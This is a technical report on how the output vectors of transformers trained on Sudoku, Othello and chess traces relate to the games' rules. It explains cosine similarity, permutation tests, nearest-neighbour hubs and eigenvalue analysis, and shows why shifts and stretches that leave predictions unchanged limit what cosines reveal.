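# How the output vectors of puzzle-trained language models reflect the rules of the puzzle

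## Output vectors, logits and the way a puzzle is turned into tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a stack of layers that each add something to an internal vector of numbers. After the last layer, the transformer compares that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output vector (many papers call it the unembedding vector). The better the match, the higher the token's score.

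Tokens can also stand for moves in a game, and then the rules determine exactly how the tokens relate to one another. In Sudoku, for instance, a 9 in row 3, column 5 and a 9 in row 3, column 8 cannot both appear in a finished grid, because each row holds each digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports that moves that fall under the same rule get similar output vectors in one Sudoku model, where the vectors cluster by row, column, box and digit. The network may have learned the rules of Sudoku, or the vectors may be similar only because certain moves turn up in similar places in the training text.

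Researchers like games for this kind of work because they know the rules exactly and control what the model trains on. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) makes a similar case for chess, where nothing is random or hidden and the moves alone determine the position.

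### From the final state to a probability

The network's last layer produces a vector f, and each token y has an output vector g(y). Both vectors have the same number of entries, 576 in the Sudoku model. The token's raw score, called its logit, is the dot product of f and g(y), which is the first entry of f times the first entry of g(y), plus the second times the second, and so on.

logit(y) = f · g(y)

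A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(y) = exp(f · g(y)) / Σ exp(f · g(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Many transformers rescale the internal vector just before this step (layer normalisation), and f then means the rescaled vector.

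A toy case with three tokens and two dimensions makes the geometry easier to see. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Output vector | Logit when f = (1, 0.5) | Probability | Logit when f = (−0.5, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 in row 3, column 5 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 59% | 0 | 7% |
| B: 9 in row 3, column 8 | (2, 0) | 2 | 36% | −1 | 3% |
| C: 4 in row 6, column 1 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5% | 2.5 | 90% |

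A and B point in roughly the same direction, so a final state that gives one a high logit tends to give the other a high logit too. The gap between their logits is f · (g(A) − g(B)). Here g(A) − g(B) is (0, 1), so the gap is the second entry of f. The model can still tell A and B apart, but only through that entry. With f = (5, 5), for example, the logits are 15, 10 and 5, and A has a probability of 99%.

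It is not obvious in advance that a good Sudoku model should have similar output vectors for A and B, because the two exclude each other and similar vectors make their logits rise together.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a change to the network added 7 to all three logits, every probability would stay the same.

### Vectors that are easy to mistake for output vectors

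A transformer also stores a vector for each token, the input embedding, which it looks up when it reads the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running sum at each position, called the residual stream, which consists of the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The final state f is this sum after the last layer. It varies with the position and the puzzle, whereas the input embeddings and output vectors are weights, which stay fixed after training.

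A token's output vector should not be expected to resemble its input embedding, even though both belong to the same token. Elhage and colleagues explain why using a model with no layers, which multiplies the input embedding of the current token directly by the output vectors. The best such a model can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token. After "Barack" the highest logit should go to "Obama", so the input embedding of "Barack" should line up with the output vector of "Obama" rather than that of "Barack". Full transformers keep this direct path alongside their layers.

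Some models use a single table of vectors for both input and output, which is called weight tying. The direct path then gives token y, coming after token x, a score of g(x) · g(y). This score is the same in either order, so "Obama" after "Barack" scores the same as "Barack" after "Obama". If all vectors have about the same length, the score is highest for a token following itself. A Sudoku solver never makes the same placement twice in succession, so the layers of a tied Sudoku model would have to counteract this high score for repetition. Tying also makes similarities between output vectors harder to interpret. With separate tables, training adjusts the output vectors only through the model's predictions, but in a tied model two moves may have similar vectors because the network treats them alike as inputs, as outputs, or both.

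Probe directions come from outside the model altogether. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains, after the model itself is finished, to read some stated fact from the residual stream. For a yes-or-no fact, with x as the residual stream at some layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow use

P(yes) = σ(w · x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the vector w and the number b to examples with known answers. The vector w is the probe direction. If the probe does well on new examples, the fact is available in the residual stream in a simple form, though this alone does not establish that the model uses it.

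The output vector for a square on a board has a different role from the probe directions for that square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes on an Othello model to read whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held a disc of the opponent. The probe directions for square A4 are used to read what is there now, while the output vector for A4 scores it as the next move. Many facts that one can probe for have no output vector, because they are not moves and so have no token. For example, a Sudoku solver needs to keep track of the fact that row 6 already contains a 4, but no token stands for that fact.

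### How a game becomes text

Researchers must decide what counts as a token before they can train a language model on a game. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board whose four centre squares are full from the start, so moves are only possible on the other 60 squares. This makes the choice easy, and Li and colleagues gave each of those squares its own token. The token does not include the disc's colour, so Black and White share an output vector for each square.

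The tokens are only labels, and as Li and colleagues point out, nothing in the input shows that square C4 lies directly below B4. The vectors also start out random, so any systematic similarity between the vectors of related moves has to come from training.

Sudoku can go into text in at least two ways. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, wrote each filled cell as three tokens: row, column, digit. A 9 in row 3, column 5 becomes "3", "5", "9". The model predicts these one after another, from three different final states, and the probability of the whole move is a product:

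p(3, 5, 9) = p(row 3) × p(column 5, given row 3) × p(digit 9, given row 3 and column 5)

The last factor uses the output vector of "9", which is the same for all 81 cells, so this move has no output vector of its own. One can compare the vectors of the nine digits with one another, but not a vector for "9 in row 3, column 5" with one for "9 in row 3, column 8".

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, fused the row, column and digit tokens into one. Each move is a three-digit number from 111 to 999, with the row first, the column second and the digit third, so 359 puts a 9 in row 3, column 5. Since no digit is zero, this gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 placement tokens. They did this to cut sequences to a third of their length and speed up training. As a side effect, every possible move has its own output vector.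 Kniazev and Fijalkow also use 729 placement tokens, so the output vectors of different moves can be compared in their model too.

Using three tokens per move does not mean that a model has learned less about Sudoku. Giannoulis and colleagues compared the two codings and found that models using either one eventually became highly accurate at filling the cells that simple rules settle. Shah and colleagues could also read from the residual stream of their three-token model which digits were still possible in each cell. The table of output vectors has no room for what such a model has learned about particular cells, so that knowledge must be in its layers and final states.

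Chess models show the same range of choices. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character of a game record. In ordinary chess notation, a knight move to f3 is written with three characters, "Nf3", and the model uses the same output vector for "f" in every move that contains that letter. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a notation that gives only the starting and destination squares, with one token for each square. The move e2e4 becomes "e2", "e4", and the vocabulary has 77 entries: 64 squares, ten symbols for pieces and three special tokens. The output vector for a square represents it both as a starting square and as a destination.

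A designer could also give every complete chess move its own token. This takes 1,968 tokens, one for each move a queen or knight could make from one square to another, plus the pawn promotions. Only this coding would allow the comparison that the 729 placement tokens allow in Sudoku.

### Sudoku and its solving traces

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, divided into nine boxes of 3×3 cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow call these 27 rows, columns and boxes substructures. Some cells, called clues, are already filled, and the solver has to fill the rest so that every substructure contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution.

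These rules give "moves under the same rule" an exact meaning. A 9 in row 3, column 5 excludes the eight other digits from that cell, and excludes a 9 from the eight other cells of the row, the eight other cells of the column, and the four cells of the box outside that row and column. That makes 28 of the 728 other placements. A 4 in row 3, column 8 is not one of them because, although it shares a row with the 9, the rules allow both in the same grid.

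The candidates of an empty cell are the digits that do not yet appear in its row, column or box. If a cell has only one candidate, that digit must go there, and the cell is called a naked single. Kniazev's earlier post on the same model, *A sudoku-solving transformer represents the board by substructure, not by cell*, gives an example at row 2, column 6. The row already contains 1 and 6, the column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the box adds 7 and 9, which leaves 8.

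A hidden single is a digit that has only one possible place left in some row, column or box, even though that cell still has several candidates. In the same puzzle, the cell at row 3, column 7 has the candidates 1, 3, 6 and 8. No other empty cell in row 3 can hold a 1, so this cell must be 1.

Many puzzles need more than this, and a program then falls back on guessing. Kniazev and Fijalkow generated their training text with a solver in the style of one that Peter Norvig published in 2006. It fills in all the naked singles it can find, then looks for hidden singles, and when both run out it picks a cell with as few candidates as possible and tries one of them. If the guess leads to a contradiction, it takes back everything since the guess and tries another candidate. The record of all this is a solving trace. Shortened, one looks like this:

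| Tokens, in order | What they record |
|---|---|
| 5 in row 1, column 1; …; 3 in row 2, column 4 | the clues |
| end-of-clues marker | the solver takes over |
| 9 in row 3, column 5; 4 in row 6, column 8 | deductions |
| guess marker; …; 1 in row 8, column 8 | a guess and what follows from it |
| retraction marker | a contradiction, so the solver gives up the branch |
| guess marker; 2 in row 8, column 8; … | another candidate for the same cell |
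| success marker | the grid is complete |

A padding token, which fills up short sequences, brings the vocabulary to 734 tokens. Giannoulis and colleagues use somewhat different markers, including the number of guesses currently open.

The trace does not include the current state of the grid. After a retraction, for example, the model has to infer from the earlier placements which cells are empty again, because no token lists them. A placement has the same token, and so the same output vector, whether the solver deduced it or guessed it.

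Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver also shuffles its deductions. When a grid has four naked singles, the trace may continue with any of them, so four different next tokens are equally correct. The best prediction splits the probability evenly among the four, which requires a single final state f to produce the same high logit with all four output vectors.

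## Ways of measuring which output vectors resemble each other

### Cosine similarity and the similarity matrix

The usual measure of how much two output vectors resemble each other is their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy case with three tokens, the two 9s in row 3 have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, 0), so their cosine similarity is 4 / (√5 × 2), or 0.89. The 4 in row 6 has the vector (−1, 2), so its cosine similarity is 0 with the first 9 and −0.45 with the second.

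Cosine similarity ignores length. Doubling a token's output vector from (2, 0) to (4, 0) would double its logit everywhere without changing its cosines. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes the cosines, even though the probabilities stay the same. Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that a suitable shift can give any two different output vectors a cosine of 1 or −1. Centring subtracts the average output vector from every output vector, so that such shifts no longer affect the cosines. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) centre their probe vectors from an Othello model for the same reason.

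Centring affects how to interpret cosines in small vocabularies. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if all n have the same length, the cosines between pairs average exactly −1/(n − 1). For 729 placements that is −0.001, which hardly matters. For the nine digit tokens of a three-token Sudoku coding it is −0.125, so two digits with a cosine of −0.1 are slightly more alike than average.

The similarity matrix holds the cosine of every pair of output vectors. With 729 placements it has 531,441 entries, but only 265,356 separate pairs, because it is symmetric and has ones on the diagonal. People mostly view it as a coloured image, so the order of the tokens strongly affects which patterns they can see. Kniazev and Fijalkow order theirs by row, then column, then digit, which makes similarities within a cell appear as small squares along the diagonal and similarities between equal digits as thin diagonal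 stripes. Ordering by digit first would swap the two patterns, and a random order would make the image look like noise.

### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.042 for the 576 dimensions of the Sudoku model. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d, which is the variance of the cosine.

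If the output vectors were random, a cosine of 0.2 between two placements picked in advance would be nearly five standard deviations from zero. But the largest cosine among all 265,356 pairs would typically be about 0.19, so anyone who searched the whole matrix for its most similar pair would find one at about that level by chance. Averages are much more reliable, because the mean over 2,000 random pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

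Cosines between trained vectors can also vary less than cosines between random ones. In Kniazev's earlier post, the cosines between placements that share no row, column, box or digit have a standard deviation of 0.007, about a sixth of the 0.042 expected for random vectors. Training seems to have spaced those vectors more evenly than chance would, so 0.042 is a poor estimate of the noise in that table.

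An untrained network is another common baseline. For output vectors, it mostly gives the same results as the random baseline, because the vectors start out random. It is still useful when the model uses the same table of vectors for input and output, or when training started from non-random values.

### Sorting pairs by what they share

One can predict from the rules of a puzzle which pairs of output vectors should be alike, then group the pairs by the features they share and report the mean cosine similarity, the spread and the number of pairs in each group. For Sudoku, the features are row, column, box and digit. Sharing or not sharing each feature gives 16 combinations, but two are impossible because tokens with the same row and column refer to the same cell and so must share a box. A third, in which all four features match, is a token paired with itself. Excluding these three leaves the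 13 kinds of pair in Kniazev's post. The post's counts add up to 729², so they include every pair twice. This does not affect the means, but a standard error computed from those counts would be too small.

A 4×4 Sudoku has four rows, four columns, four 2×2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4, which gives 64 possible placements of a digit in a cell. This example uses eight of them, a 1 in each cell of row 1 and a 2 in each cell of row 3. The rules forbid any two of these 1s together and any two of these 2s together, but allow any 1 with any 2. The vectors below are invented. They all have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25, and the example skips centring to keep the arithmetic simple.

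| Placement | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in row 1 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | (3, −4) |
| 2 in row 3 | (0, 5) | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (−4, 3) |

Sorting the 28 pairs gives:

| What the pair shares | Can both be in one grid? | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, digit and box | no | 4 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Row and digit | no | 8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
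| Column | yes | 4 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | yes | 12 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The 12 pairs of placements that exclude each other have a mean cosine of 0.45, and the 16 other pairs have a mean of −0.22. The standard deviations show that these means hide wide variation. For example, the four pairs that share only a column have cosines of 0, 0.96, −0.96 and −0.96, so their mean of −0.24 represents none of them well. The pair with a cosine of 0.96 consists of the two placements in column 2, which the rules do not connect.

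Sorting also cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. Every 1 in this example is in row 1 and every 2 is in row 3, so the vectors might be alike because of the digit, the row or the rule that combines them. A full set of placements solves this because it also contains pairs that share a digit or a row but not both.

### Correlation with the rules and the permutation test

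Instead of a table of averages, one can compute a single number for the whole matrix. Let S be the similarity matrix, and let R be a second table with a 1 for every pair that the rules exclude and a 0 for every other pair. The correlation, with all sums over the separate pairs i < j, is

r = Σ (S_ij − mean of S)(R_ij − mean of R) / √[Σ (S_ij − mean of S)² × Σ (R_ij − mean of R)²]

For the toy example, r is 0.49. A permutation test estimates how often a value that high would occur if the vectors were unrelated to the rules. The test repeatedly shuffles the vectors among the placements at random and recomputes r each time. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) lists this kind of shuffling among the standard tests for similarity matrices, which neuroscientists use to compare brain recordings with models.

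Eight vectors can be assigned to eight placements in 40,320 ways, but r depends only on which four vectors end up together, so there are only 35 cases to check. Only one case, in which the two vectors in column 2 change places, gives a higher r (0.65) than the original. The original therefore ranks second out of 35, and p = 2/35, or 0.057. The toy example's result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though its table of means looks orderly.

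With 729 placements nobody can go through every arrangement, so researchers draw a few thousand at random. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the common correction that counts the original as one more arrangement:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with r at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

This stops p from ever being exactly zero, which a limited number of shuffles could not justify.

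A low p means only that the vectors are related to R in some way. Placements that exclude each other often have the same digit, so a model whose vectors grouped only by digit would pass easily. A stricter test shuffles only among placements of the same digit. Every shuffle then preserves the similarity that comes from the digit alone, so r can differ clearly from the shuffled values only if the vectors also depend on the cells.

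R can also contain distances between squares on the board. Lee and colleagues group all 2,016 pairs of Othello squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, predict each pair's cosine from its group's mean, and report how much of the variance in the cosines these predictions explain. Their vectors come from a probe rather than from the output table, and a probe trained on random encodings of the same boards also produced some of the pattern.

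### Why the number of pairs overstates the evidence

An ordinary t-test comparing the toy example's 12 excluded pairs with its 16 allowed pairs gives p = 0.008 instead of 0.057. The t-test treats the 28 cosines as independent observations, but they come from only eight vectors. Each vector appears in seven pairs, so one unusual vector affects a quarter of the data.

Cosines also constrain each other. If a has a cosine of 0.9 with both b and c, then b and c are at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.62. In the Sudoku model, each vector belongs to 728 of the 265,356 pairs, so a standard error that treats the pairs as independent would be far too small. Shuffling avoids this problem because it moves whole vectors, which preserves the dependence between pairs in the shuffled tables.

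Shuffling also cannot show whether a result holds beyond the model tested. *Abstract representational geometry* reduces each session of its experiment to one average before testing, so that many measurements from one session are not counted as many sessions. For output vectors, the equivalent of a session is a training run. *Word Embeddings* (2020) treats the cosine of a fixed pair of words as a random quantity that varies from one trained table to the next, roughly following a bell curve. A single table can show convincingly that one model's vectors follow the rules, but showing this for transformers in general would take several models, with one number from each.

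*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) also resamples experimental conditions, to test whether a result would carry over to new ones. This matters less in Sudoku, since the 729 placements are the full set of conditions.

### Nearest neighbours

Another approach is to take one token and list its k nearest neighbours, the tokens whose vectors have the highest cosines with it. For Sudoku, a natural k is 28, because each placement excludes 28 others. One can then measure what fraction of a placement's 28 nearest neighbours are placements it excludes. The fraction expected by chance is 28/728, or about 4%. Lee and colleagues do something similar for Othello. For each square, they take as many nearest neighbours as it has adjacent squares and sort them into adjacent squares, other squares on the same row, column or diagonal, and unrelated squares.

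Nearest neighbours can mislead, because every token has them even when no other token is close. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where no two points are less than 20 apart and most are about 25 apart. When all distances are nearly equal, a little noise can change which point is closest, and a point slightly nearer the centre than the rest becomes a neighbour of very many others. Such points are called hubs.

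Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs among the output vectors of five large language models. They counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other tokens. All five models had hubs when ordinary distance was used to find the neighbours, and the biggest hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces or placeholder words.

A Sudoku vocabulary contains fewer useless tokens, but it still makes sense to leave out the markers. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their model to predict only the tokens after the end-of-clues marker, so that marker is never a correct prediction. Training can only push its logit down, and we can probably learn little about Sudoku from its neighbours.

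### Maps in two dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) centres the vectors, finds the two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ along which they vary most, and plots each vector g as the point (g · u₁, g · u₂). Multidimensional scaling starts from the distances instead. It looks for points x in the plane that minimise

Σ (|x_i − x_j| − δ_ij)²,

where δ_ij is the original distance between tokens i and j, for example √(2 − 2 cos). There are also variants that try to preserve only the order of the distances.

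Both can show a strong grouping at a glance, but at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. If a model's vectors for the nine rows are all equally far apart, any flat map has to draw some of them closer together than others. The share of the variance that a PCA plot preserves is a useful check. If the vectors varied equally in all 576 dimensions, two directions would hold only 0.35% of the variance, and the plot would be almost useless.

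*Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses PCA to plot a Sudoku solver's path through its partial solutions, and warns readers not to take the plot's geometry literally. A plot of a few vectors is easier to trust when their cosines are listed beside it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) provides both for five probe directions from an Othello model, so readers can check each distance in the plot against the corresponding cosine.

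### Eigenvalues of the similarity matrix

An eigenvector of S is a list of weights v, one for each token, that S only stretches:

S v = λ v

The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it is large when many tokens share a direction. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tokens. If m tokens have a cosine of c with each other and 0 with all other tokens, they produce one eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)c and m − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − c. Nine placements in the same cell with cosines of 0.2 would give one eigenvalue of 2.6 and eight of 0.8.

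In the toy example, only two eigenvalues are above zero, 4.96 and 3.04, because the vectors have only two dimensions. The weights for the larger one are proportional to 5, −1, 7 and 7 for the four 1s, and to −5, 1, −7 and −7 for the four 2s. These weights show the split between the digits without using any information about the rules. They also identify the two vectors in column 2 that are on the wrong side, whose weights are −1 and 1.

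Random vectors also produce large eigenvalues. For 729 random vectors in 576 dimensions, the largest is in theory about (1 + √(729/576))², or 4.5, so a single eigenvalue of 2.6 would not be unusual. Many nearly identical eigenvalues, such as one for each of the 81 cells, would be stronger evidence of structure. But when eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. A computer may then return eigenvectors that each blend several cells, and someone who reads them one by one could miss the cells entirely.

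*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies singular value decomposition, which is closely related to this method, to the output tables of three large language models and identifies the tokens most strongly associated with each direction. This doesn't require a list of rules beforehand, so it is useful for ordinary text. When the rules are known, as in a puzzle, sorting and shuffling give more precise results.

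### Vectors made from counts alone

The baselines so far all deal with chance. Another kind measures how much of the pattern is already in the training text. *Probability Signature* (2025) compares the similarity matrices of a model's input and output vectors with matrices computed only from how often tokens occur near each other. For a pre-trained language model, the counts reproduced the main blocks of similar input vectors, although according to the paper this depends on the model's starting point and the right training data.

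For Sudoku, one could count how often each of the other tokens comes directly before a given placement in the solving traces, and use the counts as that placement's vector. If these vectors grouped by row, column, box and digit just as the output vectors do, statistics about neighbouring tokens would be enough to account for the grouping. The network might still have learned more than those statistics, because the solver follows the rules of Sudoku and the counts therefore reflect them too. An output table that reflected the rules more closely than the counts do would be harder to explain by these statistics.

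## What cosine similarity between output vectors cannot show

Adding the same vector to every output vector, or stretching them all in the same way, changes the cosines but leaves every probability the same. Two networks that play identically can therefore have very different cosines for the same two moves.

### Adding the same vector to every token

If we add one vector v to every output vector, the logit of token y becomes

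f · (g(y) + v) = f · g(y) + f · v.

Adding the same vector v to every output vector adds the same term, f · v, to every token's logit, so softmax cancels it. The cosines change because the vectors move relative to the origin, from which the angles are measured.

Nielsen shows that adding the same vector v to any two different vectors a and b can make their cosine either −1 or 1. Adding v = −(a + b)/2 puts the origin halfway between them, so they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. Adding v = −a + (b − a)/2 puts the origin on the line through both but outside the segment between them, so they point in the same direction and their cosine is 1.

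Her example has five labels with the output vectors (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (−1, 0.4), (−0.8, −0.8) and (0.9, −1.2). The table shows the first two labels in three versions of the model. The final state f = (2, 1) is added here for illustration.

| v | First label | Second label | Cosine | Logits when f = (2, 1) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 2.5 and 2 | 56% and 34% |
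| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 56% and 34% |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 | −0.25 and −0.75 | 56% and 34% |

Centring turns all three versions into the same table, in which the two labels have a cosine of 0.78.

Trained language models do have a shift of this kind. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes output vectors that spread fairly evenly around a centre away from the origin. The paper attributes the shift to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to all the output vectors sum to zero at every step, so their average never moves. Adam divides each token's update by a running measure of how large that token's updates usually are, so the updates no longer sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) derives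 the shift from these token-by-token measures. Cosines between uncentred vectors therefore partly reflect the training algorithm.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) centres the output tables of several Pythia models and of OLMo-2 at every stage of training, so that the growth of the average vector does not affect the results.

### Ties for first place

After centring, each pair of tokens has a single cosine that does not depend on shifts, but we still cannot tell from it which tokens can be likely at the same time. Nielsen gives a second example with five labels whose vectors already sum to zero. The table again adds two final states to the example.

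| Label | Output vector | Logit when f = (−1, 0) | Logit when f = (−0.7, 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.4, −1) | −1.4 | −3.28 |
| 1 | (1.4, 1) | −1.4 | 1.32 |
| 2 | (−0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.32 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−0.9, −0.3) | 0.9 | −0.06 |

Labels 2 and 4 have a cosine of 0.8, but they can tie for first place only when f is zero, and then all five labels tie. Their logits are equal only when the second entry of f is zero. If the first entry is then negative, label 3 has a higher logit than both, and if it is positive, labels 0 and 1 do. Labels 1 and 2 have a cosine of about −0.6 but can tie for first place when f is not zero, as the last column shows.

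Labels 2 and 4 cannot tie for first place because label 3 lies between them, slightly further out than the line joining them. Whether two tokens can tie for first place depends on where all the other output vectors are, which the cosine between the two does not measure. Nearest neighbours don't show which tokens can tie either, for the same reason. The two nearest neighbours of label 2 are labels 3 and 4, but the labels it can tie with are 3 and 1.

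Labels 2 and 4 can still both be likely in this example. With f = (−1, 0), label 3 gets 33% and labels 2 and 4 get 30% each. They fall far behind only when the prediction is confident, as with f = (−50, 0), which gives label 3 about 99%.

Giving all the vectors the same length does not solve the problem either. Nielsen's third example has six centred vectors, all of length 1. Again, a pair with a cosine of about 0.8 cannot tie for first place, while a pair with a cosine of about −0.8 can.

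In Sudoku, a good model must often give several placements the same top probability. We cannot tell from the cosine similarities between those placements' output vectors whether the vectors allow such a tie.

### Which rankings are possible

A later version of the argument does recover some information about behaviour from cosines, but it needs the cosines between differences of output vectors. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (2026), Nielsen and Grivas ask which rankings of the tokens, from most to least likely, a model could produce for some final state. Token i ranks above token j exactly when

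f · (g(i) − g(j)) > 0.

A complete ranking is a list of such inequalities, and whether one f can satisfy them all depends on the angles between the difference vectors. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all pairs of difference vectors determine which rankings are possible, and that the cosines between the output vectors do not.

Their poster illustrates this with two models that have identical cosines, although one of them can never put class 3 first. A small invented case shows how that can happen, even with centred vectors:

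| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| D | (−2, −2) | (−1.25, −1.25) |

Each token's vector points in the same direction in both models, so the cosine between any two tokens' vectors is also the same in both. In model 1, f = (1, 1) gives C the highest logit. In model 2, C's vector is a weighted average of the other three vectors, with weights 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. For every f, C's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it can never be higher than all three.

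Cosines are more informative for sigmoid classifiers, which accept or reject each label separately instead of ranking the labels against one another. Suppose a Sudoku network marks a placement y as part of the solution whenever f · g(y) is positive. It could never mark both of two placements whose output vectors had a cosine of −1, and it would always mark both or neither if the cosine were 1. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines of all pairs determine which combinations of answers such a classifier can give. The poster lists Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, as an example of such a classifier. The result does not carry over to language models, because they use softmax.

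### Stretching the output vectors

Centring does not remove the second freedom. Let A be any invertible matrix, and let a new model use the vectors

g′(y) = A g(y) and f′ = A^(−T) f,

where A^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of A. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so f′ · g′(y) = f · g(y), and every logit stays the same.

In the three-token example from the start of the report, the two 9s in row 3 had the vectors (2, 1) and (2, 0), and the 4 in row 6 had (−1, 2). Suppose A halves the first entry of each output vector and doubles the second, while the first entry of each final state is doubled and the second is halved.

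| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| The two 9s in row 3 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| The first 9 and the 4 | 0 | 0.83 |

The final state (1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.25), and the logits are still 2.5, 2 and 0. But the output vector for the first 9 now has a higher cosine similarity to the vector for the 4 than to the vector for the other 9.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem earlier in matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. It gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying any coordinate of every item vector by a non-zero number, and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that number, leaves all predictions unchanged. Under one of the two common training objectives, all the versions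 produced this way are equally good. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these versions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. The same trained model gave very different cosine similarities between the items depending on which rescaling they chose.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested stretches on trained image classifiers. He multiplied the last internal vectors of a small network for handwritten digits by an invertible matrix and undid this in the output weights. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the internal vectors of different images changed by 0.13 on average. Images kept about eight of their ten nearest neighbours on average (a Jaccard overlap of 0.72). In a second network, trained on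 photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05 and the neighbour lists overlapped about as much. Cain measured internal vectors, not output vectors, but the same algebra applies to both.

Many transformers allow some of these stretches without a change in architecture, because they multiply each entry of the final state by a learned number just before taking the dot products. Tripling one entry of every output vector and dividing the corresponding learned number by three changes the weights but leaves the function the same. A stretch that mixes entries may need a different architecture to produce the new final states.

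*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a known theorem that, under a mild condition called diversity, two models of the same dimension give identical probabilities if and only if a combination of shifts and stretches turns one into the other. Diversity means that the final states span all the dimensions, and so do the differences between output vectors. This requires more tokens than dimensions, and the Sudoku model has 734 tokens and 576 dimensions.

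### Does training settle the matter?

One reply is that training favours some equivalent versions over others. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises large weights. In the second objective that Steck and colleagues study, separate penalties on the item vectors and the user vectors have a similar effect. Suppose the squares of one coordinate add up to *a* over the items and *b* over the users. Multiplying that coordinate by *s* in the item vectors and dividing it by *s* in the user vectors changes its part of the penalty to *s*²*a* + *b*/*s*². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so only one amount of stretching minimises the penalty for each coordinate. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines.

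A weight decay penalty on the output table would also favour centred vectors, because the sum of squared lengths is smallest when the average is zero. In practice the effect can be weak. Stollenwerk and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments but do not count it among the methods that suppress the common shift.

The penalty selects a unique version, but the similarities it gives may not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best. They expect deep networks to be harder to interpret than matrix factorisation, because different layers may have different penalties. In a transformer, weight decay acts on the output vectors directly but on the final states only through the weights that produce them, so the simple balance between the two sums does not hold.

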